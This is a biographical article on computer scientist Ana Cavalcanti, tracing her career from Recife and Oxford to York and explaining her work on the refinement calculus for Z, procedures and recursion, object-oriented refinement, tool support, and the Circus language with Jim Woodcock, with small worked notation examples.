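# Ana Cavalcanti: a career from refinement calculus at Oxford to robot verification at York

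## Who is Ana Cavalcanti, and how did she get from Recife to York?

Ana Cavalcanti is a computer scientist at the University of York who works on mathematical ways of checking that software does what its designers intended. According to the Royal Academy of Engineering's *Professor Ana Cavalcanti*, she leads RoboStar, a centre of excellence on software engineering for robots, and holds a Chair in Emerging Technologies from the Academy. She studied in Recife, Brazil, took a doctorate at Oxford in 1997, and taught in Recife and at Kent before moving to York in 2004.

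Cavalcanti works in formal methods, which describe software mathematically so that people can prove claims about its behaviour or check them exhaustively. She first worked on deriving ordinary programs from precise descriptions of their task, then on software for aircraft and other systems whose failure can kill, and turned to robots late in her career.

### Recife and Oxford, 1987 to 2002

Cavalcanti earned her BSc (1987) and MSc (1990) in computer science at the Federal University of Pernambuco (UFPE). Her first publication, in 1987 while she was still an undergraduate, won her a prize from the Brazilian Computer Society. The master's was a research degree that typically took two to three years full time, and she needed it to get funding for a doctorate. The fullest account of these years is the University of York's *Short biography*, which she wrote mostly in the first person.

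In 1990 Cavalcanti became a research scientist at ITEP, the technology institute of the state of Pernambuco, where she worked on projects that brought university research into companies. In a CV written long afterwards, she credits that job with turning her towards formal methods that industry could use, and her later moves support this account.

Cavalcanti's ITEP post ran until 1997, the year of her doctorate, but she was already publishing from Oxford in November 1995, when *A weakest precondition semantics for Z* (Cavalcanti and Woodcock, 1995) appeared there as a 55-page report. Jim Woodcock became her longest-standing collaborator. Presumably she kept the Recife post while she studied abroad, though neither her biography nor the University of York's staff page, *Ana Cavalcanti*, gives details of the arrangement or the date she started at Oxford. Her thesis, *A refinement calculus for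 Z* (1997), written at Wolfson College, gave a method for deriving programs from descriptions in a notation called Z.

She then returned home to a permanent lectureship at UFPE, in what she calls the top Brazilian research group in formal methods. She stayed until April 2002 and supervised many research students. By her own account, she received the Brazilian Research Council's highest rating for people with her level of experience.

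### Kent, York and the fellowships

In May 2002 Cavalcanti became a lecturer at the University of Kent at Canterbury. She writes that she was drawn to Britain by its safety-critical industry, the firms that build systems on which lives depend. She hoped to collaborate with them, and a Royal Society Industry Fellowship let her do so from October 2003 to September 2007. It placed her with QinetiQ, a British defence technology company, to work on avionics (aircraft electronics and software).

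According to her biography, Ana Cavalcanti moved to York in 2004 as a Senior Lecturer.

Cavalcanti joined York in 2004 as a Senior Lecturer, became a Reader in 2010 and has been a Professor since 2013. Her biography gives only the years, but she probably started at York in autumn 2004, since her post at Kent ended that September. Her title is "Professor of Computer Science" on York's staff page and "Professor of Software Verification" in her biography on York's site. She was also a visiting professor at Université Paris-Sud in 2009 and 2011.

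She was still a Reader when she won a Royal Society Wolfson Research Merit Award, which she held from 2012 to 2017. The Royal Society (2012) named 19 holders in that round and listed her project as "Formal methods in the verification and certification of safety-critical systems". The scheme helps universities attract or keep scientists by offering up to five years' funding, mainly as a salary supplement of £10,000 to £30,000 a year (Royal Society, 2011). The University of York's *National recognition for outstanding scientist* (2012) explained her aim by noting that software has no warranty comparable to the comprehensive ones sold with televisions and laptops.

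The University of York's *List of publications* for Cavalcanti shows several papers on robot controllers by 2017, and others on a version of Java for safety-critical systems. She received the Royal Academy of Engineering chair in 2018 to pursue the long-term vision of RoboCalc, a robotics project, according to the University of York's *Royal Academy of Engineering Chair on Emerging Technologies* (2018).

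### Offices in the field

Cavalcanti chairs the board of Formal Methods Europe, an association that runs the field's main symposium, sponsors smaller meetings and has committees on teaching and industry. She has been chair since at least March 2019, according to DataMod's speaker biography, *Ana Cavalcanti* (2019). Her board term expired at the general meeting in Tokyo on 21 May 2026, and the agenda, Formal Methods Europe's *FME Annual General Meeting 2026* (2026), shows that the board had nominated her for another term, to 2029. Formal Methods Europe's *The Current Board* still listed her as chair in August 2026.

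Formal Methods Europe had 503 members at the end of 2025, according to its *Management Report for 2025* (2026). About 77% came from academic institutions and 15% from commercial ones. Cavalcanti came to Britain to work with industry, but these figures suggest that the field is still mostly academic. She is also the association's liaison on the British Computer Society's formal methods committee, according to BCS's *FACS*.

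According to the Royal Society's *Ana Cavalcanti*, she has served on the editorial boards of *Formal Aspects of Computing*, *IEEE Transactions on Software Engineering* and, from January 2023 to December 2025, *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society A*. She has chaired the programme committees of conferences including the second World Congress on Formal Methods, held in 2009, ten years after the first. In 2024 she and Dirk Beyer edited the proceedings of a European conference on fundamental approaches to software engineering.

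### Why a frozen robot matters

In an early 2025 interview with Scientific Computing World, *Designing laboratory robots*, Cavalcanti described a robot going down the steps of a hospital. When a laptop freezes, as sometimes happens, its owner can restart it, but if the robot's software freezes, the robot may fall and hurt someone. Many robots can stand still safely, but one halfway down a staircase may need to keep moving to stay upright.

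Software can freeze even when no single line is faulty. Suppose a robot has a controller and a leg motor. The controller waits for the motor's ready signal before ordering a step, but the motor waits for the order before sending that signal. Each rule looks sensible alone, but together they leave both parts waiting for ever, which computer scientists call a deadlock. In a larger system, the sequence of signals that causes a deadlock might arise once in 10,000 descents, so a team that tested 1,000 would have about a nine-in-ten chance of missing it.

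A formal method uses a mathematical model, instead of a sample of test runs, to check whether any run of that model can deadlock. Cavalcanti compares this to civil engineering, where an engineer can use the size of the pipes and the flow of water to establish that a tap will deliver enough water before the house is built.

For parts that signal to each other, she uses CSP, or Communicating Sequential Processes, a notation by the British computer scientist Tony Hoare. A CSP model lists the events in which each part can take part, and their order. A shared event happens only when both parts are ready for it. The robot's two parts look like this:

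```
Controller = ready → step → Controller
Motor      = step → ready → Motor
```

The arrow means "and then", and the name at the end of each line starts the cycle again. At first the controller can only accept *ready* and the motor can only accept *step*, so nothing can happen. Swapping the two events in the second line removes the deadlock.

Model checking finds such faults automatically by exploring all the states of a model to see whether a property holds. In this example, each part has two positions in its cycle, which gives at most four combinations, and the checker finds the dead end at the first. But the number of combinations grows quickly, and ten parts with ten positions each can have ten billion. Model checking also has other uses. In AIhub's *Interview with Christopher Chandler* (2024), Chandler describes using it to plan several moves ahead for a wheeled robot that must avoid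 immediate danger.

Theorem proving uses logical deduction, so it does not have to check states one by one. To prove that a battery's charge never exceeds 100%, however long the system runs, it is enough to show that the charge starts at or below 100% and that no action can take it from there to above 100%. One reason Cavalcanti gives for using proof is that some systems with many parts running at once are too large for model checking.

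Such analysis has caught a fault in a surgical robot's software. Medical Xpress (2013) reported that a team separate from Cavalcanti's examined the software, which was meant to keep a surgeon's tool inside set boundaries. In some geometrical configurations, the safety feedback from two adjoining boundaries cancelled out, and the tool could pass the limit. The researchers used their own software to generate examples of the failure, then devised a new algorithm and proved it safe.

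Cavalcanti does not expect proof to replace testing. She told Scientific Computing World that robots wear out and develop faults, and that a robot in a laboratory cannot predict when a person will walk in front of it. A proof about a model applies to the real robot only as far as the model matches it, and engineers need trials to check the match.

A robot that never freezes may still do the wrong thing. To rule that out, someone has to write a specification, a precise statement of what a program must do, but not how. A small example is "On stairs, choose a speed above zero and no greater than 0.3 metres per second."

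Refinement means replacing a specification or program with another that is acceptable wherever the first was. "Choose 0.2 metres per second" refines the rule about stairs, because anyone who accepts every speed in the range must accept 0.2, but "Choose 0.5" does not. If a second description refines the first and a third refines the second, the third also refines the first, so a developer can move from specification to program in small steps and justify each one separately. In their overview of the subject, Cavalcanti, Sampaio and Woodcock treat programs as part of a wider space of specifications, so the same refinement ordering applies to both.

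Longer specifications need a notation, and Z is one that rests on set theory and logic. Its users describe a system's states and operations in named boxes, or schemas. One schema might declare that a robot's battery charge is a whole number from 0 to 100. Another, for taking a step, might contain two conditions:

```
charge ≥ 5
charge′ = charge − 5
```

The plain name stands for the charge before the step, and the name with a dash stands for the charge after it. The schema relates the two charges and contains no instructions for a computer. It doesn't specify what happens when the charge is below 5. A programmer who makes the robot call for help in that case has refined the schema, because the program still does everything the schema requires.

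*A Refinement Calculus for Circus* (Oliveira, 2004), written at Kent while Cavalcanti taught there, distinguishes formal techniques that focus on data from those that focus on behaviour. The Z schema describes the battery's data, while the exchange of signals between parts appears only in the CSP model, which omits the battery. Cavalcanti and Woodcock later combined the two notations. Cavalcanti's doctorate dealt with an earlier problem in Z alone. A specifier could state exactly what a program had to do, but had no fully formalised method for deriving code from the schemas.

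## What did her Oxford thesis add to Z, and how did she extend it in Recife?

Z lacked a method for deriving programs, which refinement calculi provided. A refinement calculus is a set of proved laws for turning a specification into a program in small, justified steps. However, Henson and Reeves observe in *A logic for schema-based program development* that refinement calculi lacked an expressive language for writing specifications. Other researchers had already tried to combine the two when Cavalcanti wrote her thesis. Her version, ZRC, builds on the refinement calculus of Carroll Morgan, a computer scientist then at Oxford.

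### Specifications as programs

Morgan put specifications and programs into a single language, so a half-finished development can contain both. He wrote a specification like this:

```
w : [pre, post]
```

The frame, *w*, lists the variables that the program may change. The precondition, *pre*, describes the starting states in which the program has to work, and the postcondition, *post*, describes the states in which it has to finish. *On the Refinement Calculus* (Morgan, Robinson and Gardiner, 1988) collected the early papers on the idea.

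In this notation the earlier rule about stairs becomes `speed : [true, 0 < speed ≤ 0.3]`. The precondition *true* always holds, so the program must work from any starting state. In a specification with a stricter precondition, any outcome is acceptable from a starting state that fails it, even a program that never stops.

The notation needs a mathematical meaning before anyone can prove laws about it, and Morgan used one from the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra. Dijkstra's function *wp*, short for weakest precondition, takes a program *p* and a desired result ψ, and *wp.p.ψ* describes every starting state from which *p* is certain to stop with ψ true. If a program subtracts 5 from a robot's battery charge and the desired result is a charge of at least 20, the weakest precondition is a charge of at least 25. Requiring at least 50 would also guarantee the result, but it would rule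 out starting states that work.

For a specification, the definition is:

```
wp.(w : [pre, post]).ψ  =  pre ∧ (∀ w • post ⇒ ψ)
```

In words, the precondition must hold, and every final value that the postcondition permits must make ψ true.

Refinement now has an exact definition: *p2* refines *p1* if *wp.p1.ψ* implies *wp.p2.ψ* for every postcondition ψ. Whatever *p1* guarantees from some starting state, *p2* must guarantee from there too. For the stairs, the weakest preconditions of three possible results are as follows, where `:=` means "set to":

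| Desired result | The rule about stairs | speed := 0.2 | speed := 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| speed ≤ 0.3 | true | true | false |
| speed > 0 | true | true | true |
| speed = 0.2 | false | true | false |

Setting the speed to 0.2 refines the rule, because its column is true wherever the rule's column is true. Setting it to 0.5 fails this test in the first row.

### From a schema to code

A developer using ZRC begins with a conversion law, which translates a Z schema into Morgan's form. In that form, which marks the starting value with a subscript zero, the battery schema for taking a step becomes:

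```
charge : [charge ≥ 5, charge = charge₀ − 5]
```

ZRC keeps Z's own conventions for such details, but the content is the same. A refinement law then lets the developer replace the specification with an assignment, provided the assignment achieves the postcondition whenever the precondition holds. This condition is called a proof obligation. For `charge := charge − 5`, the developer has to show that if the charge is at least 5, the assignment reduces it by 5 and keeps it between 0 and 100. This is obvious, so the derivation is complete.

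Longer derivations use more laws. One splits a specification into two that run in sequence, and others introduce loops or local variables. A developer may also weaken a precondition, so that the program works from more starting states, or strengthen a postcondition, so that fewer final states are allowed.

The conversion can be harder than it looks. Z's users need not write a precondition separately, because it is the condition under which some acceptable result exists. In the battery schema, the range of 0 to 100 would imply `charge ≥ 5` even if the specifier had left that line out. Other cases are much harder, such as Henson and Reeves's example of sorting, where proving that a sorted arrangement always exists may amount to devising a sorting algorithm.

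Cavalcanti drew on earlier refinement techniques for Z and added a complete formalisation. The Z standards panel had proposed a relational meaning for the notation, in which an operation is a set of permitted pairs of before and after states. Cavalcanti and Woodcock constructed a weakest precondition meaning from the panel's relations and showed that the two correspond exactly. This gave some assurance that proofs in ZRC were about the same Z that other people used. Cavalcanti then derived every law of ZRC from this meaning, including laws for procedures, recursion and changes in how a program stores its data. Cavalcanti and Woodcock (1998) called the result "a theory of refinement for Z" in *ZRC*.

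In *A refinement calculus for Z*, Cavalcanti conceded that proving a law correct doesn't show that developers will find it useful, or that the whole set of laws is large enough. Her three case studies showed that ZRC could be useful, but she wrote that they were "by no means enough" to establish the general adequacy of its laws. Since Z does not enforce one way of structuring a specification, she expected particular systems to require new laws, as two of the case studies already had.

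Henson and Reeves describe ZRC as the most recent, comprehensive and formal attempt to join Z to the refinement calculus, but they object to "stringent and unwelcome" side conditions on its laws for combining schemas. The problem comes from the frame, which lists the variables a specification may change. In Z, one schema can describe a robot's charge and another its position, and a specifier can join them with "and" to describe both. In Morgan's notation, a specification with only the charge in its frame forbids any change of position, so it contradicts one that requires the robot to move. Henson and Reeves were proposing a rival method, which drops the rule that everything outside the frame stays fixed, but their objection still seems serious because building large specifications out of small schemas is one of Z's main attractions.

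### The inconsistency in Morgan's calculus

While working on ZRC, Cavalcanti and her co-authors found a fault in how the underlying calculus handled procedures and parameters. A procedure is a named piece of program that other parts can call, and parameters let the caller pass values in and out. Morgan had set out to simplify the use of these features, separately or together, in *Procedures, Parameters, and Abstraction* (1988). Woodcock, Cavalcanti and Sampaio reported in *Procedures, Parameters, and Substitution in the Refinement Calculus* (1997) that his treatment was inconsistent.

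In *Procedures and Recursion in the Refinement Calculus* (1998), Cavalcanti, Sampaio and Woodcock attributed the problem to an unfortunate design decision. Morgan treated parameters as global variables, which belong to the whole program, and defined parameter passing as substitution, in which the caller's variable or value replaces the parameter's name. The combination led to unexpected results. The calculus is supposed to make checking the finished program unnecessary, but with inconsistent laws, a developer could justify every step and still arrive at a wrong program.

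Ralph-Johan Back, working in Finland, had a model without this fault. In his model a parameter is local to the procedure. When a caller passes a value *e*, the program creates a fresh variable, copies *e* into it and runs the procedure's body on the copy:

```
(val n • p)(e)  =  |[ var l • l := e ; p[n\l] ]|
```

Here *p[n\l]* means the body *p* with the fresh name *l* in place of *n*. A procedure whose whole body is `n := n + 1` changes only the copy, so it has no effect on its caller. The same is true if the body is `n := n + 2`, so the two procedures are equivalent even though their bodies are not.

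Back had offered no refinement laws for developing procedures, though, and a large stock of laws was what made Morgan's calculus attractive to programmers. Cavalcanti and colleagues kept Morgan's style and derived the laws from Back's definitions. One of them permits this step:

```
x : [true, x = y + 1]  =  (val n • x : [true, x = n + 1])(y)
```

The law applies only if the value passed in does not mention a variable in the frame. If the caller passed *x* instead of *y*, the right-hand side would add 1 to *x*, while the left-hand side would require *x = x + 1*, which no program can achieve. They proved the law by calculating the weakest precondition of each side and showing that the two are equal. Of the paper's eight such laws, three correspond to laws that Morgan already had. The other five, which introduce procedures and calls to them, were new as far as the researchers knew.

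### Deriving a factorial program

The paper's small example is the factorial. The factorial of *y*, written *y!*, is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *y*, and 0! is 1. The specification asks for a program that sets *x* to that value, for any whole number *y* from zero upwards:

```
x : [true, x = y!]
```

The developer decides to write a recursive procedure, one that calls itself, and declares it with a specification of its own:

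```
proc Fact (val n • {N = n} x : [true, x = n!])
variant N is n
main program:  x : [true, x = y!]
```

The variant guarantees termination because it is a whole-number expression that every recursive call must make smaller and that can never fall below zero. Here the variant is *n*, and *N* records its value when a call begins. The part in braces is an assumption that the developer may use in later proofs. Every specification refines itself, so without a variant the laws would let a developer implement `Fact(n)` by calling `Fact(n)`, which would run for ever.

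Finishing the main program takes only two laws. The law for passing values rewrites it as the specification of *Fact* applied to *y*, and another replaces that specification with the call `Fact(y)`.

The body of the procedure has two cases. If *n* is 0, the answer is 1. Otherwise *n!* equals *(n − 1)!* times *n*, so the program can first set *x* to *(n − 1)!* and then multiply by *n*:

```
if n = 0 → x := 1
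[] n > 0 → (val n • {0 ≤ n < N} x : [true, x = n!])(n − 1) ;
           x := x × n
fi
```

The long expression in the second case is the original specification of *Fact*, now applied to *n − 1*. Only the assumption has changed. It requires the new argument to be at least 0 and smaller than *N*, and *n − 1* satisfies both conditions, because *n* is above 0 and equals *N*. The law for recursive calls needs exactly this, and it lets the developer put `Fact(n − 1)` in place of the expression. The name *N* has done its job and disappears:

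```
proc Fact (val n •
    if n = 0 → x := 1
    [] n > 0 → Fact(n − 1) ; x := x × n
    fi)
main program:  Fact(y)
```

If *y* is 3, the program calls *Fact* with 3, 2, 1 and 0. The last call sets *x* to 1, and the earlier ones then multiply it by 1, 2 and 3 to give 6.

Cavalcanti and her two colleagues also tackled a harder problem from Morgan's textbook, finding the area of the largest rectangle that fits under a bar chart. The lowest bar splits the problem, because the largest rectangle lies wholly to the left of that bar, lies wholly to its right, or spans the full width at its height. For bars of height 2, 1, 4 and 4, these candidates have areas of 2, 8 and 4, so the answer is 8. Morgan's derivation contained steps that no law of the calculus justified, because there were no laws for introducing procedures, variants and recursive calls. The new laws justified those steps, and the researchers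 reported that the laws sufficed for every example in Morgan's book. They expected the same of most examples in practice but had not shown it.

### Objects

Back in Recife, Cavalcanti set out to extend refinement to object-oriented languages such as Java and C++. Programs in these languages consist of classes, which are templates for objects that combine data with procedures called methods. A class can have subclasses that replace some of its methods, so a call such as `robot.move()` may run one piece of code for a wheeled robot and another for a legged one, depending on which object is there when the program runs. Replacing a procedure's name with its body is no longer enough, because there may be several bodies.

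In *A Weakest Precondition Semantics for an Object-Oriented Language of Refinement* (1999), Cavalcanti and David Naumann of the Stevens Institute of Technology gave a mathematical meaning to ROOL, a language they designed to be similar to Java but simple enough to reason about. The precondition of a method call has a case for each class the object might belong to, covering what that class's version of the method requires. They defined methods with Back's parametrised commands, so the repair to Morgan's calculus also applied to ROOL.

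ROOL has no pointers, which is a large omission. Each variable in ROOL has its own copy of an object, whereas in Java two variables can refer to the same object, so a change made through one is visible through the other. Cavalcanti and Naumann acknowledged that pointers are everywhere in practice, but argued that programmers have ways of isolating deliberate sharing and that many situations don't need sharing. They also excluded methods that call each other in a circle, which made their definitions easier to justify.

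An extended version, *A weakest precondition semantics for refinement of object-oriented programs* (2000), still presented the results as a first step toward a refinement calculus. In *Algebraic Reasoning for Object-Oriented Programming*, Borba, Sampaio and colleagues, including Cavalcanti, later proved a set of laws sound for a similar language. They also showed that these laws are enough to reduce any program in the language to a standard form close to an ordinary program without objects, though the work still did not cover sharing.

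### Tools for long derivations

Deriving even a factorial program takes several applications of refinement laws to produce a few lines of code, and real programs are far longer. Cavalcanti and her students accepted that derivations by hand are long and repetitive, so they built software to help.

Oliveira, Xavier and Cavalcanti, in *Refine and Gabriel*, describe a tool named Refine. Its user selects part of a program and picks a law from a list. Refine checks that the law fits, makes the change and adds any proof obligations to a list. One example is whole-number division, which finds the quotient *q* and remainder *r* of *a* divided by *b*:

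```
q, r : [a ≥ 0 ∧ b > 0,  a = q × b + r ∧ 0 ≤ r < b]
```

The derivation takes four steps. The developer splits the specification in two, sets *q* to 0 and *r* to *a*, introduces a loop that runs while *r* is at least *b*, and fills in the loop body, which adds 1 to *q* and subtracts *b* from *r*. When the program divides 17 by 5, *r* goes from 17 to 12, then 7, then 2, and *q* ends at 3.

Many programs with loops follow the same pattern, and ArcAngel is a language for recording such a pattern once. A developer writes a sequence of laws as a tactic and then applies the tactic as a single law, which cuts the division example from four steps to two. A tactic can also include alternatives, and if one leads to a dead end, the search goes back and tries another. Computer scientists call this kind of choice angelic, and ArcAngel extends an earlier tactic language named Angel. Marcel Oliveira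 developed ArcAngel and Gabriel, an add-on that runs the tactics inside Refine, in a master's thesis that Cavalcanti supervised in Recife. Oliveira (2002), in *ArcAngel*, credits Woodcock with the name.

In *ArcAngel*, Oliveira, Cavalcanti and Woodcock gave the tactic language a mathematical meaning and proved more than seventy laws about it, which let a developer reason about a tactic before using it. But tactics answer only part of the objection. In the division example, the tactic produces the same proof obligations as the separate steps, so the developer writes less but has just as much to prove. The saving is also small because the derivation has only four steps. Tactics should help more where the same strategy recurs many times.

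By 2004, Refine had been used for teaching for almost three years. Its designers had chosen not to build it on a theorem prover, so students needed to know only the refinement calculus. In later work at York, Cavalcanti and colleagues acknowledged that this choice also meant nobody could independently verify the laws that Gabriel used. The laws had proofs on paper, but users had to trust that the programmers had entered them correctly.

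## What have Cavalcanti and Jim Woodcock built together?

The main thing Cavalcanti and Jim Woodcock have built together is Circus, a language for developing systems whose parts both hold data and signal to each other. The programs that ZRC produces, such as the factorial, take some values, compute a result and stop, but a robot's controller has to keep running and exchange signals with motors and sensors.

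Cavalcanti and Woodcock began publishing together in 1995. Woodcock, a British computer scientist, worked at Oxford until 2001. He had co-written a textbook on the Z notation and helped apply it to CICS, IBM's transaction-processing software. In 2000 he visited Cavalcanti in Brazil during a sabbatical, and they formed a reading group with Augusto Sampaio, a computer scientist from Recife who had done his doctorate at Oxford under Tony Hoare. The group read *Unifying Theories of Programming*, a 1998 book in which Hoare and He Jifeng set out UTP, a framework for giving different programming languages a common mathematical basis.

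The readers noticed that Hoare and He's account of CSP, in the chapter on communicating systems, already allowed for program variables and assignments. They wondered what would happen if they used Z to specify a CSP process's data, and that question led to Circus. *UTP, Circus, and Isabelle* (2023), the research group's own history of the project, reports that its authors have produced more than 150 publications on UTP.

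Woodcock left Oxford for Kent, where Cavalcanti joined him in 2002, and both later moved to York. They kept their connection to Recife and, with Sampaio, edited *Refinement Techniques in Software Engineering*, the volume from a summer school held there in 2004. Woodcock headed York's computer science department from 2012 to 2016 and retired from York in 2024, but has continued to work at Aarhus University in Denmark and Southwest University in China.

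### A process with its own data

A buffer stores numbers and releases them, oldest first, when another part of the system requests them. Z can describe the stored list but not the rule that a sender must wait when the buffer is full. CSP can describe that rule, but Oliveira, Cavalcanti and Woodcock note in *A UTP semantics for Circus* (2009) that CSP has no concise way to describe complex data.

Other researchers had already combined Z with CSP, usually by tying each event to one operation on the data. Woodcock, Cavalcanti and Freitas, in *Operational Semantics for Model Checking Circus*, grant that this arrangement lets people analyse the data and the communication separately with existing tools. But it forces every program into the same architecture, which doesn't suit many of them. As far as Oliveira and colleagues knew, the earlier combinations also lacked a refinement calculus for developing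 code.

A Circus process contains a private state, described in Z, and a set of actions that can change the state and communicate on channels. A main action fixes the order in which everything happens. Here is the buffer, with the Z schemas put into words:

```
process Buffer
  state    buff : a list of numbers
           size : the length of buff, at most maxbuff
  Input  = size < maxbuff & input?x → (add x to the end of buff)
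  Output = size > 0 & output!(head buff) → (remove the head of buff)
  main     empty buff ; then repeat (Input □ Output)
```

The expression `input?x` receives a number on the channel *input* and names it *x*, and `output!(head buff)` sends the oldest number in the list. The box between *Input* and *Output* means that the buffer's users choose between them. Other processes cannot read *buff* and can affect it only through the two channels.

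The condition before each `&` is a guard. When the buffer is full, the guard on *Input* is false, so the action blocks and the sender waits. The Z schema that adds the number has the same condition as its precondition. Without the guard, the schema could run when the buffer is full, and the process would then diverge, meaning that it could go on to communicate in any way at all.

### One meaning for both halves

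UTP treats every specification and every program as a predicate that relates an observation at the start to a later one. In Circus, the observations are the values of the program's variables and four other things:

| Name | What it records |
|---|---|
| okay | whether the process is stable, as opposed to diverging |
| wait | whether it is waiting for an interaction, as opposed to finished |
| tr | the events so far, in order |
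| ref | events that the process is refusing |

A dash marks the later observation, as in Z. Suppose the buffer has room for two numbers and has just received a 7. Then *okay′* and *wait′* are true, and *tr′* is the earlier history with *input.7* added at the end. The refusals in *ref′* may include *output.8* but cannot include *output.7* or any input.

Hoare and He's healthiness conditions rule out predicates that describe things no process could do. One condition, `tr ≤ tr′`, requires the later history to begin with the earlier one, so no process can undo an event. Another prevents a process from starting while the process before it is still waiting.

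Oliveira and colleagues bring in the data half with ZRC's conversion law, and the healthiness conditions then turn the converted schemas into predicates of the same kind as the CSP half. One definition of refinement now covers everything:

```
P refines S  if  [P ⇒ S]
```

The square brackets mean "for all values of the observations", so every observation of *P* must be one that *S* permits. A buffer with room for only one number would refuse further input after receiving the 7. The two-place buffer never refuses input at that point, so the smaller buffer does not refine it. Refinement does not compare the processes' private states, so a developer can replace the list with a completely different way of storing the numbers.

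### Splitting the buffer

In *A Refinement Strategy for Circus* (2003), Cavalcanti, Sampaio and Woodcock turn this central description of the buffer into a set of small parallel processes. They change the data, reorganise the actions around the new data and then split the process, repeating the cycle as often as necessary.

The new data consist of a cache for the oldest number and a ring for the rest. The cache keeps the next output ready, so a receiver does not have to wait while the buffer fetches it. The ring is an array whose ends join, with one index, *bot*, for its oldest number and another, *top*, for the next free place. A buffer with room for four numbers needs a ring of three places, and it might look like this:

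```
old state:  buff  = ⟨5, 8, 2⟩
new state:  cache = 5    ring = [empty, 8, 2]    bot = 2    top = 1
```

Reading the cache and then the ring from *bot* onwards gives back the old list. The two indices are equal both when the ring is empty and when it is full, so the new state must also record how many numbers the ring holds.

Each schema needs a new version. An arriving number goes into the cache if the buffer is empty and into the ring otherwise. After an output, the oldest number in the ring, if any, moves into the cache. The developer has to prove that each new schema works wherever the old one did, and that its results all match ones the old schema allowed. The output also needs a short proof that the cache equals the head of the old list whenever the buffer is not empty. Further laws extend these results to guards, communications, choices and loops, so the new main action can keep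 the structure of the old one.

The actions still stand in the way of a split, because storing a number in the ring changes both *ring* and *top*. The remedy is to add communication inside the buffer. A controller keeps the cache and the indices, and it sends the ring a position and a number on a new channel, *write*. A second channel, *read*, brings numbers back. Once no action changes both groups of variables, a single law turns the two groups into processes:

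```
Buffer = (Controller ∥ Ring) \ {write, read}
```

The bars mean that the two processes run in parallel and synchronize on the channels *write* and *read*, and the backslash hides those channels from other processes. A second cycle splits the ring into three cells, each a process that stores one number, so the single buffer has become four processes.

The general laws do not directly cover the hardest step in this development. The original buffer has one loop, whereas the controller and the ring have a loop each, and moving a loop inside a parallel combination does not usually preserve the program's meaning. Cavalcanti and colleagues needed a special lemma to show that it does here. They sketch the proof, a calculation they call "simple, although lengthy", instead of giving it in full. That is a lot of mathematics for a four-place buffer, and a developer with a different system might well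 need another lemma.

### Fire alarms, aircraft and Java

Oliveira, Cavalcanti and Woodcock applied the strategy to an industrial fire-control system for a building with two protected areas, each divided into two zones. In automatic mode, a fire in one zone sounds the alarm, and a fire in the second zone of the same area starts a countdown to a gas discharge. In three cycles of refinement, they turned a central specification into separate controllers for the system, its display and each area. They then translated the result into Java by fixed rules, so that they could trace the code back to the model. This is better evidence than the buffer example that the method can handle a realistic design, although its inventors applied it themselves.

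In CSP, any number of processes can take part in one event, but the Java library that the researchers used for the translation allowed only two. While working on a controller for a steam boiler, the group used the laws of Circus to derive a protocol that replaces an event shared by many processes with events between pairs of processes. Angela Freitas and Cavalcanti later automated the translation from Circus to Java.

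QinetiQ, where Cavalcanti held her industry fellowship, supported Circus for years. It was interested in avionics, where engineers draw a control law as a diagram showing how a controller computes its commands from its measurements, and programmers write the code in Ada, a language common in safety-critical systems. The aim was to verify that the code does what the diagram prescribes. A Circus model of the diagram can serve as the specification that the Ada program has to refine.

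In separate work in 2003, Atiya, King and Woodcock used Circus to describe the protected objects of Ravenscar, a restricted form of Ada's tasking that makes programs with several concurrent tasks easier to certify. Tasks share data through these objects, which control access to it. Atiya, King and Woodcock proved, among other properties, that the objects cannot deadlock. Their proofs hold for any number of tasks, whereas an earlier team had model-checked protected objects with three.

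Safety-Critical Java is a subset of Java for systems that must respond on time, so a model of it needs deadlines. Versions of Circus that include time express a deadline with a strange device called a miracle. In Morgan's notation it is `w : [true, false]`, a program that always stops and makes a false statement true. No computer can run it, but it is useful in a definition:

```
b deadline 10  =  do b, or after 10 time units behave as the miracle
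```

Since the miracle can never happen, the definition rules out any state in which ten units have passed without *b*. A program that might miss the deadline therefore does not refine the definition. In 2019 Miyazawa, Cavalcanti and Wellings published SCJ-Circus, a version of the language for specifying Safety-Critical Java programs and developing them by refinement. Java developers could use it to get from a specification to a program, as Z users could with ZRC.

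The largest application of Circus came from outside the York group. Leonardo Freitas and John McDermott used it at the US Naval Research Laboratory to write a 4,500-line specification of Xenon, a secure version of the software that lets several virtual computers share one machine. Their work suggests that Circus can describe a large real system, though Freitas already knew the language well, having written his doctoral thesis on it at York.

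### Infinite data

FDR, a widely used model checker for CSP, explores a finite diagram of states and transitions. For a process that receives any whole number and then stops, FDR would need a separate branch for each number, so the diagram would never end. A process that sends 0, then 1, then 2 and so on would also have an endless diagram, because it never returns to an earlier state.

Woodcock and colleagues designed a checker for Circus that puts whole sets of values on a single transition. The process that receives a number then needs only one branch, and the counting process needs four states and four transitions if it keeps its current number in a variable. But the checker can no longer answer every question by searching, because it may have to determine whether a condition holds for all the values in an infinite set. That takes a theorem prover and sometimes a person.

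The checker's designers thought this would be bearable. Most checks fail while a user is still correcting a model, and they expected similar proof obligations to recur, so the user could gradually automate them. They made this prediction before the checker was finished. Freitas completed his thesis on model checking Circus in 2006.

Another option is to keep the difficult data away from an ordinary checker. In the steam-boiler example, one process analyses the messages from the sensors and pumps and passes short summaries to a second, which decides what to do. The second process is small enough for FDR to check automatically.

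### Laborious proofs and Isabelle/UTP

Theorem proving copes with infinite data but takes much more work. In 2003 Cavalcanti and colleagues called machine-checking the proofs of their laws "very labour-intensive". The original definition of Circus also translated each program into a Z specification, which was enough for reasoning about a particular program but gave no way to state a law about all programs. The later UTP definition made this possible, and Oliveira and colleagues proved more than 92% of 146 proposed refinement laws. Oliveira also built the UTP theories in a theorem prover, where some of his proofs ran to hundreds of lines.

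Simon Foster began a more automatic successor, Isabelle/UTP, at York in 2012, as part of a European project on large systems made of other systems. Isabelle is a proof assistant: it checks every step of a proof and can find many steps by itself. A simple law about swapping two assignments shows what Foster was up against:

```
(x := e ; y := f)  =  (y := f ; x := e)
```

The law holds only if *x* and *y* are different variables, *f* does not depend on *x*, and *e* does not depend on *y*. If *f* were *x + 1*, swapping the assignments would give *y* a value based on the old *x*. But Isabelle's logic has no function that lists the names in an expression, and such a list would not reliably show dependence anyway, since *x × 0* mentions *x* without depending on it.

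Oliveira had found a way to express dependence by meaning instead of by name, but his tool automated little. Abderrahmane Feliachi and colleagues in France had built one with good automation that could not express such conditions. Foster's first version followed Oliveira's approach, and it struggled even with small examples. He and his colleagues then rebuilt it around lenses. A lens is a pair of functions, *get* and *put*, that read and write one part of a program's state. With lenses, "*e* does not depend on *x*" becomes an equation that Isabelle can work with:

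```
e(put x v s) = e(s)    for every value v and state s
```

In words, writing any value into *x* leaves the value of *e* unchanged.

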